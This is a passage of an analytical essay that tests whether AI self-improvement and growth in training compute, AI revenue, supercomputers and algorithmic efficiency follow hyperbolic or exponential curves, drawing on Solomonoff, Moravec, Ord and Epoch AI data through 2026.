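Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which AI began as a field, quantified the feedback loop in which computers speed up their own design. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version of his idea. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on these computers take over the research needed to keep it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years.

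The original model is about numbers of researchers and money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, writes c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. His equations are

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that spending on AI hardware adds artificial researchers, and that each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. R is yearly spending, measured as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to buy machines equal to the whole human community. The second equation makes the percentage growth rate of x proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years. Combining the equations gives

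dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with p = 2. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving his equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Spending has a modest effect on the date because computing gets cheaper even without help from AI. Once R is small, cutting it to a tenth delays the infinity point by only about 13 years, the time people alone would need to make computers ten times cheaper.

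To find a date, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he took to match the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, they would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R = 0.1 and put the infinity point about 11 years later, in 2036. The table follows his equation through those 11 years.

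| Years after the start | Size of the community | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | zero |

Solomonoff did not expect the infinite value in the last row. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to introducing a century of science and invention, from relativity and automobiles to lasers, in a single year.

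But even the hundredfold growth depends on the last stretch of the curve. Between the rows for 10 and 100, the price of computing falls about a hundredfold in just over a year, a drop that would have taken people alone 27 years. Solomonoff recognised this as the weak point. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies had arrived, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see several more on the way, but beyond those he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past". His model has the same problem as Stine's speed curve, which also needed new inventions to arrive on schedule.

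The model also sets no minimum time for any step. If spending rises to $10 billion a year, the equation reaches infinity in about six months, even though a chip factory takes years to build.

Solomonoff's hardware forecast had two large errors in opposite directions. The thousandfold fall in price that he expected by 2025 had already happened by about 1994, according to Nordhaus's figures. But his estimate for the brain was probably far too low. In 1985, $10 million bought about 10^10 calculations per second by Kurzweil's formula, a millionth of what Kurzweil later thought a brain required. In an afterthought, Solomonoff conceded an error of only a factor of 3 to 10, and thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the research community by at least the same factor. He argued that the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have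 to communicate slowly in words. Economists who model research usually assume the opposite, that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because some duplicate each other's work.

Solomonoff's scenario required a general theory of problem solving as well as cheap hardware. He expected the theory within 1 to 50 years, and thought it would take roughly another decade to turn it into a machine with human ability in several fields.

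### How fast each generation must improve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed. He first assumes that each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers contribute as well, in proportion to their speed,

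dW/dt = 1 + V

where the 1 stands for the human contribution. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which reaches infinity at t = 0.

In this model, the singularity might be hard to see coming in the data. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Two years before the singularity, computers contribute as much to research as people do. Seven years before it, they contribute a tenth as much, and speed is growing only 10 percent faster than it would without them. Nobody could detect such a small change in the hardware records, where growth rates often varied by far more from one decade to the next.

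Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". Independent ideas multiply one another's effects, as when one engineer finds a faster sorting method and another shrinks the circuits. But new ideas often make old ones obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is only exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is W², and growth again reaches a singularity in finite time.

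Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the gap between growth rates that produce a singularity and those that don't. Setting dx/dt equal to any power of x above 1 produces one, so he tried functions that grow more slowly. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has no singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets produces one.

Ord restates the threshold in terms of generations of machines. If the first generation takes two years to produce its successor and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9, … years, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 2/2, 2/3, … years, and the total grows without limit. The tenth generation finishes after 5.9 years, the thousandth after 15 and the millionth after 29. In this second case, speed grows roughly exponentially,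 even though computers do all the research.

Readers objected to the assumptions soon after the 1999 equations appeared. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney argued that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers and people. The reply was that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Both criticisms also apply to Solomonoff's model. The equations show what follows if the feedback is strong enough, but neither Moravec nor Solomonoff measured its strength.

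### Why A log A never reaches infinity

A continuous equation dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity only if the integral of 1/f(A), the total time A needs to reach infinity, is finite. When f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last, but each squaring takes the same time. Going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so A never gets there. When f(A) = A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

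The range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, but a real process could fall within it. Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's suggestion that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n. Ord gives a similar example for research. If each AI researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, then total progress is proportional to A log A. He considers this plausible but fragile, because growth would fall below the range if ideas became modestly harder to find.

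### When each round takes time

In a continuous equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, people have to finish building a new chip or training a new model before it can help with research. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go around this feedback loop once.

Adding this delay changes the result completely. Take dA/dt = A², starting from 1, with time in years. The continuous curve reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that the improvement arrives once a year, so that each year A² is added to A. The sequence is

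1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

A grows extremely fast, roughly as a double exponential, but it is finite at the end of every year. No choice of f can change that while each round lasts a year, because only finitely many rounds finish by any date and each adds a finite amount.

The doubling time still shrinks towards zero in this example. A doubles once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, or about once every 34 days. A forecaster who saw only the doubling times might extrapolate them to zero and predict a date for the singularity, as one could do with Gray's figures for hardware. Ord points out that doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of the improvement it brings. Larger improvements can drive the doubling time towards zero, but they can't produce a singularity unless the rounds keep getting shorter.

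The rounds have to shorten quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In the table, the loop with rounds of 1/2^n years meets this condition, but the loop with rounds of 1/n years does not.

| Rounds completed | Years elapsed with rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Years elapsed with rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | just under 1 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 1 | 14.4 |

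As with the waits between new types of vehicle, the rounds have a finite total if the nth round takes 1/2^n years, in this case one year, but not if it takes 1/n years. With rounds of 1/n years, the third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four together and the eight after those. Each further group, with twice as many rounds as the one before, also adds more than half a year, so the total grows without limit.

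Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without bound from round to round. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the sum is finite but capability levels off, capability stays below its ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which end before the date the sum converges to.

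Both conditions are necessary. If the nth round takes 1/n years, capability never reaches infinity, even if it doubles every round. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years, capability reaches infinity at the end of the first year, even if the nth round adds only 1/n, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how much it could achieve. The second of these loops has one, but the first would matter far more in practice. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and doubles capability, so capability rises a billionfold within four years. In the second, capability starts at 1, and the nth round takes 1/2^n years and adds 1/n, so capability has not yet risen sevenfold by the 169th round. That round is shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, below which current physics gives no clear account of time. The second loop has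 a singularity only if rounds keep getting shorter past that point.

One could object that AI research does not proceed in rounds, because developers make small improvements all the time. Ord addresses this with a continuous equation in which today's growth depends on capability some fixed time ago. Capability then grows smoothly but still never reaches infinity in finite time, because the rate of improvement during each delay period depends only on levels of capability already reached, which are finite. To reach infinity in finite time, the delay would have to shrink towards zero fast enough.

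### Steps that can shrink and steps with a floor

*A computer to think about*, a note by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, describes a hypothetical machine that takes one second for the first step of an endless loop and doubles its speed at every step, so that it would finish within two seconds. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the machine would also have to halve in size at each step, and would soon have to be smaller than an atom.

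AI research has more ordinary limits, which vary widely. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software around the model that organises its work, in seconds.

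Faster computers shorten the parts of these loops that consist of thinking, writing code or running simulations, but they speed up the physical steps much less. A leading chip spends about three months in the factory, and new factories and new kinds of lithography equipment take years to develop. Solomonoff's loop depended on new hardware, so it included all of these steps. His hundredfold community needed the price of computing to halve every two weeks, which means several times during the production of a single batch of chips.

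Training a model is more flexible. AI systems could make training more efficient, and a developer who needs half as much computation can finish a run in half the time. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a loop in which each generation speeds up the training of the next. Ord notes that they don't suggest this could continue indefinitely. Each update in a training run starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips can't shorten the run without limit. The developer may also prefer to use the saved computation to train a better model in the same amount of time, which increases the improvement per round without shortening the rounds.

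The fastest loops have no such wait, but they improve only a small part of the system. Ord thinks that an agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold might make some gains but would then run out of improvements, because the model inside it stays the same. To keep improving, it would need a better model, and the generation time would again include training. His theorem doesn't prove that scaffold gains run out, but the judgement is reasonable, because a very short loop produces a singularity only if its gains have no ceiling.

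Even a short minimum generation time has a large effect. In the simple version of Solomonoff's argument, the first doubling takes two years. The table shows how many doublings are completed if part of each round takes a fixed time and only the rest halves with every doubling of speed.

| Fixed part of each round | Improvement after 4 years | Improvement after 10 years | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
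| None | infinite | undefined | zero |
| 1 month | 16-fold | 2 × 10^22-fold | 1 month |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 16,000-fold | 6 months |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 256-fold | 1 year |
| The whole 2 years | 4-fold | 32-fold | 2 years |

A fixed month, only about 4 percent of the initial two-year round, is enough to remove the singularity. The improvement is then 16-fold on the date when the original argument reaches infinity. Growth settles into an exponential in every row with a floor. But even with a fixed part of six months, the improvement after ten years is about 500 times what people would have achieved at the old rate.

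These figures assume that every round doubles speed, no matter how advanced the technology is. Hardware that improved at the rate in the row with a one-month floor would reach the physical limits on chips well before the tenth year.

### A faster exponential, then a plateau

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, might have four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at the human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, rounds of research get shorter and growth is superexponential. When the rounds approach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling. This assumes each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

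The ceiling could be lower than perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible limits, such as the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve, and a lack of training data in some fields. Progress might also stall earlier because of limitations in the AI system that began the process.

A hyperbola could fit the second phase well, particularly if each round is shorter than the last by a constant percentage. But the date it gives for the infinity point would be wrong, because the curve stops applying once the rounds stop shortening. A forecaster who uses this mechanism can estimate the shortest possible round and say beforehand where the hyperbola should give way to an exponential. This partly answers the complaint that a forecaster can blame any failed hyperbola on a breakdown nobody specified in advance.

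Capability measurements alone can't confirm that a singularity is coming. Whether the generation times have a finite sum depends on the whole future sequence, and they may stop shrinking just after the latest measurement. Ord would still count a period in which improvement outpaces capability as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise tasks with answers that a computer can check. These reports would show whether generations are getting shorter, as Solomonoff's argument requires, which a rising capability curve does not establish.

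In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he took the possibility seriously. In his paper, he warns against taking much comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Safety research and the public's ability to understand and respond might not speed up nearly as much.

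## Computing power used to train AI models

Solomonoff's loop depended on computing getting cheaper. Training compute has grown much faster than the price of computing has fallen, because AI developers have also bought more chips and run them for longer. That growth sped up sharply around 2010, so training compute is a natural trend to test for a hyperbola.

### How analysts estimate training compute

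Few developers publish the training compute of their models. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis first published in 2018 as *AI and Compute*, describes two ways to estimate it. An analyst who knows a model's design can count the operations needed to run the model on one training example, then multiply by the number of examples and by three, because learning from an example takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, usually about a third.

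The two methods agree closely for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, 90 times each, which comes to 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The training took five to six days on two graphics cards, which gives an estimate of 5.0 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Neither method works if the developer reveals nothing about the design or the hardware. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores and labels the results as low-precision. These estimates can't be used to test whether more compute leads to higher scores, because Epoch AI assumes that it does when making them.

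### The doubling time that failed

Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. OpenAI calculated a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5-fold a year.

We can test this rate against GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At this rate, training compute would have doubled about 19 times by GPT-4's release, and the largest model would have used about 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extrapolation is more than 4,000 times too high. Between the two models, training compute doubled about every nine months.

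OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, but it made no forecast for 2023 and warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last. The trend broke almost immediately. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On OpenAI's trend, it would have used over 500 times as much.

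Measurement error can't explain why extrapolating OpenAI's trend failed. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were off by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months using 31 systems from about the same years. OpenAI had measured the growth correctly, but its series ended with an unusually expensive project. Outside estimates put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

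A cost calculation in 2018 would have shown that this growth in computing power could not last long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so it considered absolute limits far away. But if price-performance doubled every two and a half years, the cost of the largest cluster would have had to grow almost ninefold every year to sustain the trend, rising from $5 million to $1 trillion within six years. Carey (2018) argued within weeks of OpenAI's analysis that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

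### One jump is not a hyperbola

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems released between 1952 and 2022. Until 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (95 percent range: 17 to 29 months), which is close to Moore's law. After 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0). From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of models 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, for which compute doubled every 9.9 months.

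The first break is much better established than the second. Moving the start of the deep learning era from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the results. The researchers picked the group of very large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that the contrast between growth before and after 2010 suggests "the possibility of smoothly accelerating growth over time". To check this, we can place each of the two main doubling times in the middle of its era and draw a straight line through them. The doubling time on that line reaches zero in late 2028. A hyperbola with that date also predicts how the doubling time should have changed since 2010.

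| Period | Doubling time on the hyperbola | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 7.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 2016–2022 | 4.4 months | 6.7 months |
| 2020–2026 | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |

The last measured value covers only the largest language models, and the first two have wide margins of error. Even so, the measured doubling time hardly changed between the first row and the last, whereas the hyperbola requires it to fall by almost two-thirds. Under the hyperbola, the doubling time would be less than a month by November 2026.

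A single jump to a faster rate can't distinguish a hyperbola from two exponentials, because a line drawn through any two doubling times will eventually reach zero if the second is shorter. The evidence has to come from growth within each period. The jump of 2010 can also be explained without feedback. Researchers discovered that neural networks trained on graphics processors kept improving as the networks grew, so they began using more processors. According to OpenAI, most large results used one to eight processors between 2012 and 2014 and 10 to 100 in the next two years. Greater willingness to spend can make compute grow faster for years, but it need not lead to a second jump.

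Epoch AI also compared the curves formally on models released between 2010 and May 2024. For 333 notable models, the hyperbola scored 2.7 points worse than the exponential on the Bayesian information criterion, too small a difference to choose between them. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released, the hyperbola scored 37 points worse, and it fit worse than the exponential in every random resampling of the data. A piecewise exponential fit these models best, with growth slowing in about 2018. Excluding two unusually large AlphaGo programs, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after the slowdown.

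The 37-point gap makes the evidence against the hyperbola look stronger than it is. A hyperbola whose singularity is far enough away is almost an exponential, so it should score worse by little more than the penalty for an extra constant. The version that Epoch fitted evidently could not come that close to an exponential. The slowdown is better evidence against the hyperbola, because a hyperbola's growth rate never falls.

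The exponential also did reasonably well out of sample. Among models released before mid-2020, training compute grew by an estimated 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, a wide range that includes GPT-4.

### What happened to the trend after GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. There is little evidence for the past year. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the fivefold trend has continued, the largest run should by now be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders can't check this because there seem to be no documented public estimates for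 the leading closed models of 2026.

The best models are no longer necessarily trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI had used more compute for each new model but probably did not for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

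Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, the stage after pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. In late 2024, new post-training methods that taught models to reason step by step let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI had not yet learned to apply these methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, and it had little time to experiment because of competition.

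Epoch expected this saving to be temporary, because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Total research compute did not fall. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

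A series that counts only final training runs can therefore grow more slowly while developers use more compute overall. It is also becoming less clear what counts as a model's training compute. If a large model writes training material for a small one, an analyst has to decide whether to include the large model's training in the small one's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) avoids some of these problems by estimating all the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

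### More chips, longer runs and more money

Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips per training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold measured directly, because many models lack figures for one or more of the factors.

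More chips and longer runs both cost money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the largest runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now gives 3.5-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, and higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute. At that rate, training compute would double about every two years if spending stopped rising, roughly as it did before 2010. If compute instead grows 4.2-fold a year and cost 2.4-fold, higher spending accounts for about three-fifths of the growth.

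Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If their length grew 1.53-fold a year, it would go from three months to more than two years in five years. By the end of a run that long, the chips and methods chosen at the start would be out of date, and the developer would have done better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI suggests that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 for this reason, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

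### Revenue that pays for more compute

AI companies could create a feedback loop by spending their revenue on compute that earns them still more revenue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes such a "reinforcing cycle", in which investment pays for better infrastructure, better infrastructure leads to more capable systems, and those systems attract users and further investment.

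The cycle is plausible, but it does not by itself produce a hyperbola. Let C be computing capacity, and suppose that revenue is proportional to C^q and that companies spend a fixed share of it on new chips. If the price of computing is constant, then

dC/dt = kC^q

When q = 1, each chip earns the same amount regardless of how many there are, and C grows exponentially. If chips also get cheaper at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, k rises exponentially and C grows as a double exponential. A finite-time singularity requires q above 1, meaning that each chip earns more as the total number of chips grows.

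Until 2025, revenue grew about as fast as computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2024, while global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). OpenAI's share of that capacity may have changed, so these figures show only that q could be close to 1.

Revenue seems to have grown faster in 2026. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cites unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion in September. If these figures are right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in nine months. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*,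 cites a single source for a figure of over $65 billion for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

This is the best evidence for q above 1, but scarcity could also explain it. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Companies with too few chips can charge more, drop their least profitable uses or move chips from research to paying customers. These steps raise revenue per chip for a while, but they don't produce the continued rise with the number of chips that a hyperbola requires.

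Most of the money for new chips does not yet come from AI revenue. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to raise capital spending by 77 percent, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026. The combined reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $135 billion a year, is less than a fifth of that sum, which also pays for buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. The companies cover the difference with earnings from advertising, online retail and other cloud services, or with borrowing. The investment therefore depends more on expectations about AI than on current AI revenue, which is likely to change much more slowly than those expectations can.

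### Power, memory and construction time

Pilz and colleagues analysed about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The computing power of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold. Each year, their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and the electrical power they needed doubled. In March 2025 the largest machine, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts.

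If these trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues thought that the chips and money would probably be available, but that power would be the main constraint because no existing industrial site uses that much. Developers could avoid that limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

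The machines built since then provide a small out-of-sample test. Starting from Colossus, the trends predict a power of about 950 megawatts and a performance equivalent to about 920,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for November 2026. Epoch AI reports that the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and that Colossus 2, the largest, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The exponential prediction was almost exactly right for power and about 40 percent too low for performance. One large machine can't show that growth has sped up, particularly since the dataset behind the trend covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

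Electrical power has so far been less of an obstacle than Pilz and colleagues expected. Epoch AI has published an argument that it is less of a bottleneck than many people think. Epoch AI also found that the supply of AI chips in 2025 depended mainly on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and on advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components.

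Construction time limits the loop more directly. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and a developer can't train a model on it and sell the results until it is built. These rounds of building, training and selling would have to keep getting shorter for the loop to reach infinity. Epoch AI expects them to get longer, because larger projects have longer lead times. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion programme of data centres, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and was due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

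### Is the growth rate rising?

The table compares earlier and later growth rates for each part of the loop.

| Quantity | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the ten largest models | 6.9-fold (2010 to mid-2020) | 4.2-fold (2018 to May 2024) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | About 6-fold (2023) | 2.5-fold (since 2024) |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold (2016 to 2024) | 3.5-fold (current estimate) |
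| Capital spending of large technology firms | 1.7-fold (2023 to 2025) | 1.8-fold (planned for 2026) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over 3-fold (2024 to 2025) | About 5-fold (first nine months of 2026, unconfirmed) |

Growth in compute has slowed, and revenue is the only financial measure whose growth has clearly sped up. Capital spending and training costs also appear to be growing faster than before, but the change in capital spending's growth rate is small, and the two estimates of training cost cover different sets of models. Chip sales growth fell partly because it was returning to normal after 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips.

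The current figures for supply are consistent with one another. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If spending rises by 70 to 80 percent a year, the computing power sold should grow by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7 a year, close to the 2.5 that Epoch measures. The world's total stock of AI computing power grew faster than this in 2025, but its growth should slow towards the same rate unless sales speed up. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would then need a rising share of the world's chips. That share has some room to rise, because the leading AI developers still use less than half of the chips.

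Even the present exponential growth can't last long. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would equal today's entire world output, about $115 trillion, around 2035. Hyperbolic growth would reach that level sooner. Epoch AI similarly expects that, after a few more years of growth, further scaling would require "an economic transformation".

Growth could still accelerate for a few years before then. If the 2026 surge in revenue is helping to expand supply, the computing power of chips sold per quarter should be growing clearly faster than 2.5-fold a year by about 2028, once new memory factories and data centres have had time to open.

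## The efficiency of AI algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency is the other component of effective compute. Published estimates of its doubling time have fallen from 16 months in 2020 to 9 in 2022, 8 in 2024 and under 5 in 2025. The sequence looks hyperbolic, but each figure comes from a different study, and the studies differ in the tasks they cover, their statistical methods and what they count as progress.

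### Measuring against a fixed target

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 popular models and compared them with AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

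If efficiency grows g-fold a year, its doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln g

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2/ln 3, or 7.6, months. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years works out to 1.72-fold a year, or a doubling time of 15.4 months, which is close to the published figure.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance target. Epoch AI points out that early models could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. Early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case almost all of the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

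### Scaling laws that shift over time

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image-recognition systems at once, so they did not have to choose a single target. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. That is 2.5-fold a year (10^0.4), or a doubling time of 9 months, with an interval of about 5 to 15 months. Both studies covered image recognition and much of the same period, so the drop from 16 months to 9 is probably due more to the change of method than to faster progress.

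Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text) from its size and its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, the formula uses "effective" values of N and D that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, even if the actual values stay the same. A newer model then performs like a larger one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so better algorithms increase effective compute at a rate equal to the sum of these two growth rates.

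Fitting the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best of around 90 versions of the equation together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

This equation assumes a constant rate of progress, so its doubling time is an average and can't show whether progress sped up. Versions in which α and β changed over time, so that the benefit of better algorithms depended on a model's size, predicted the performance of unseen models almost as well. The estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

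In a 2026 Epoch AI review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls Parker Whitfill's criticism of the 2024 study potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. If developers with more compute also had better algorithms, for example, the fit would attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Whitfill argued that the bias could go either way and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

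### Gains that grow with scale

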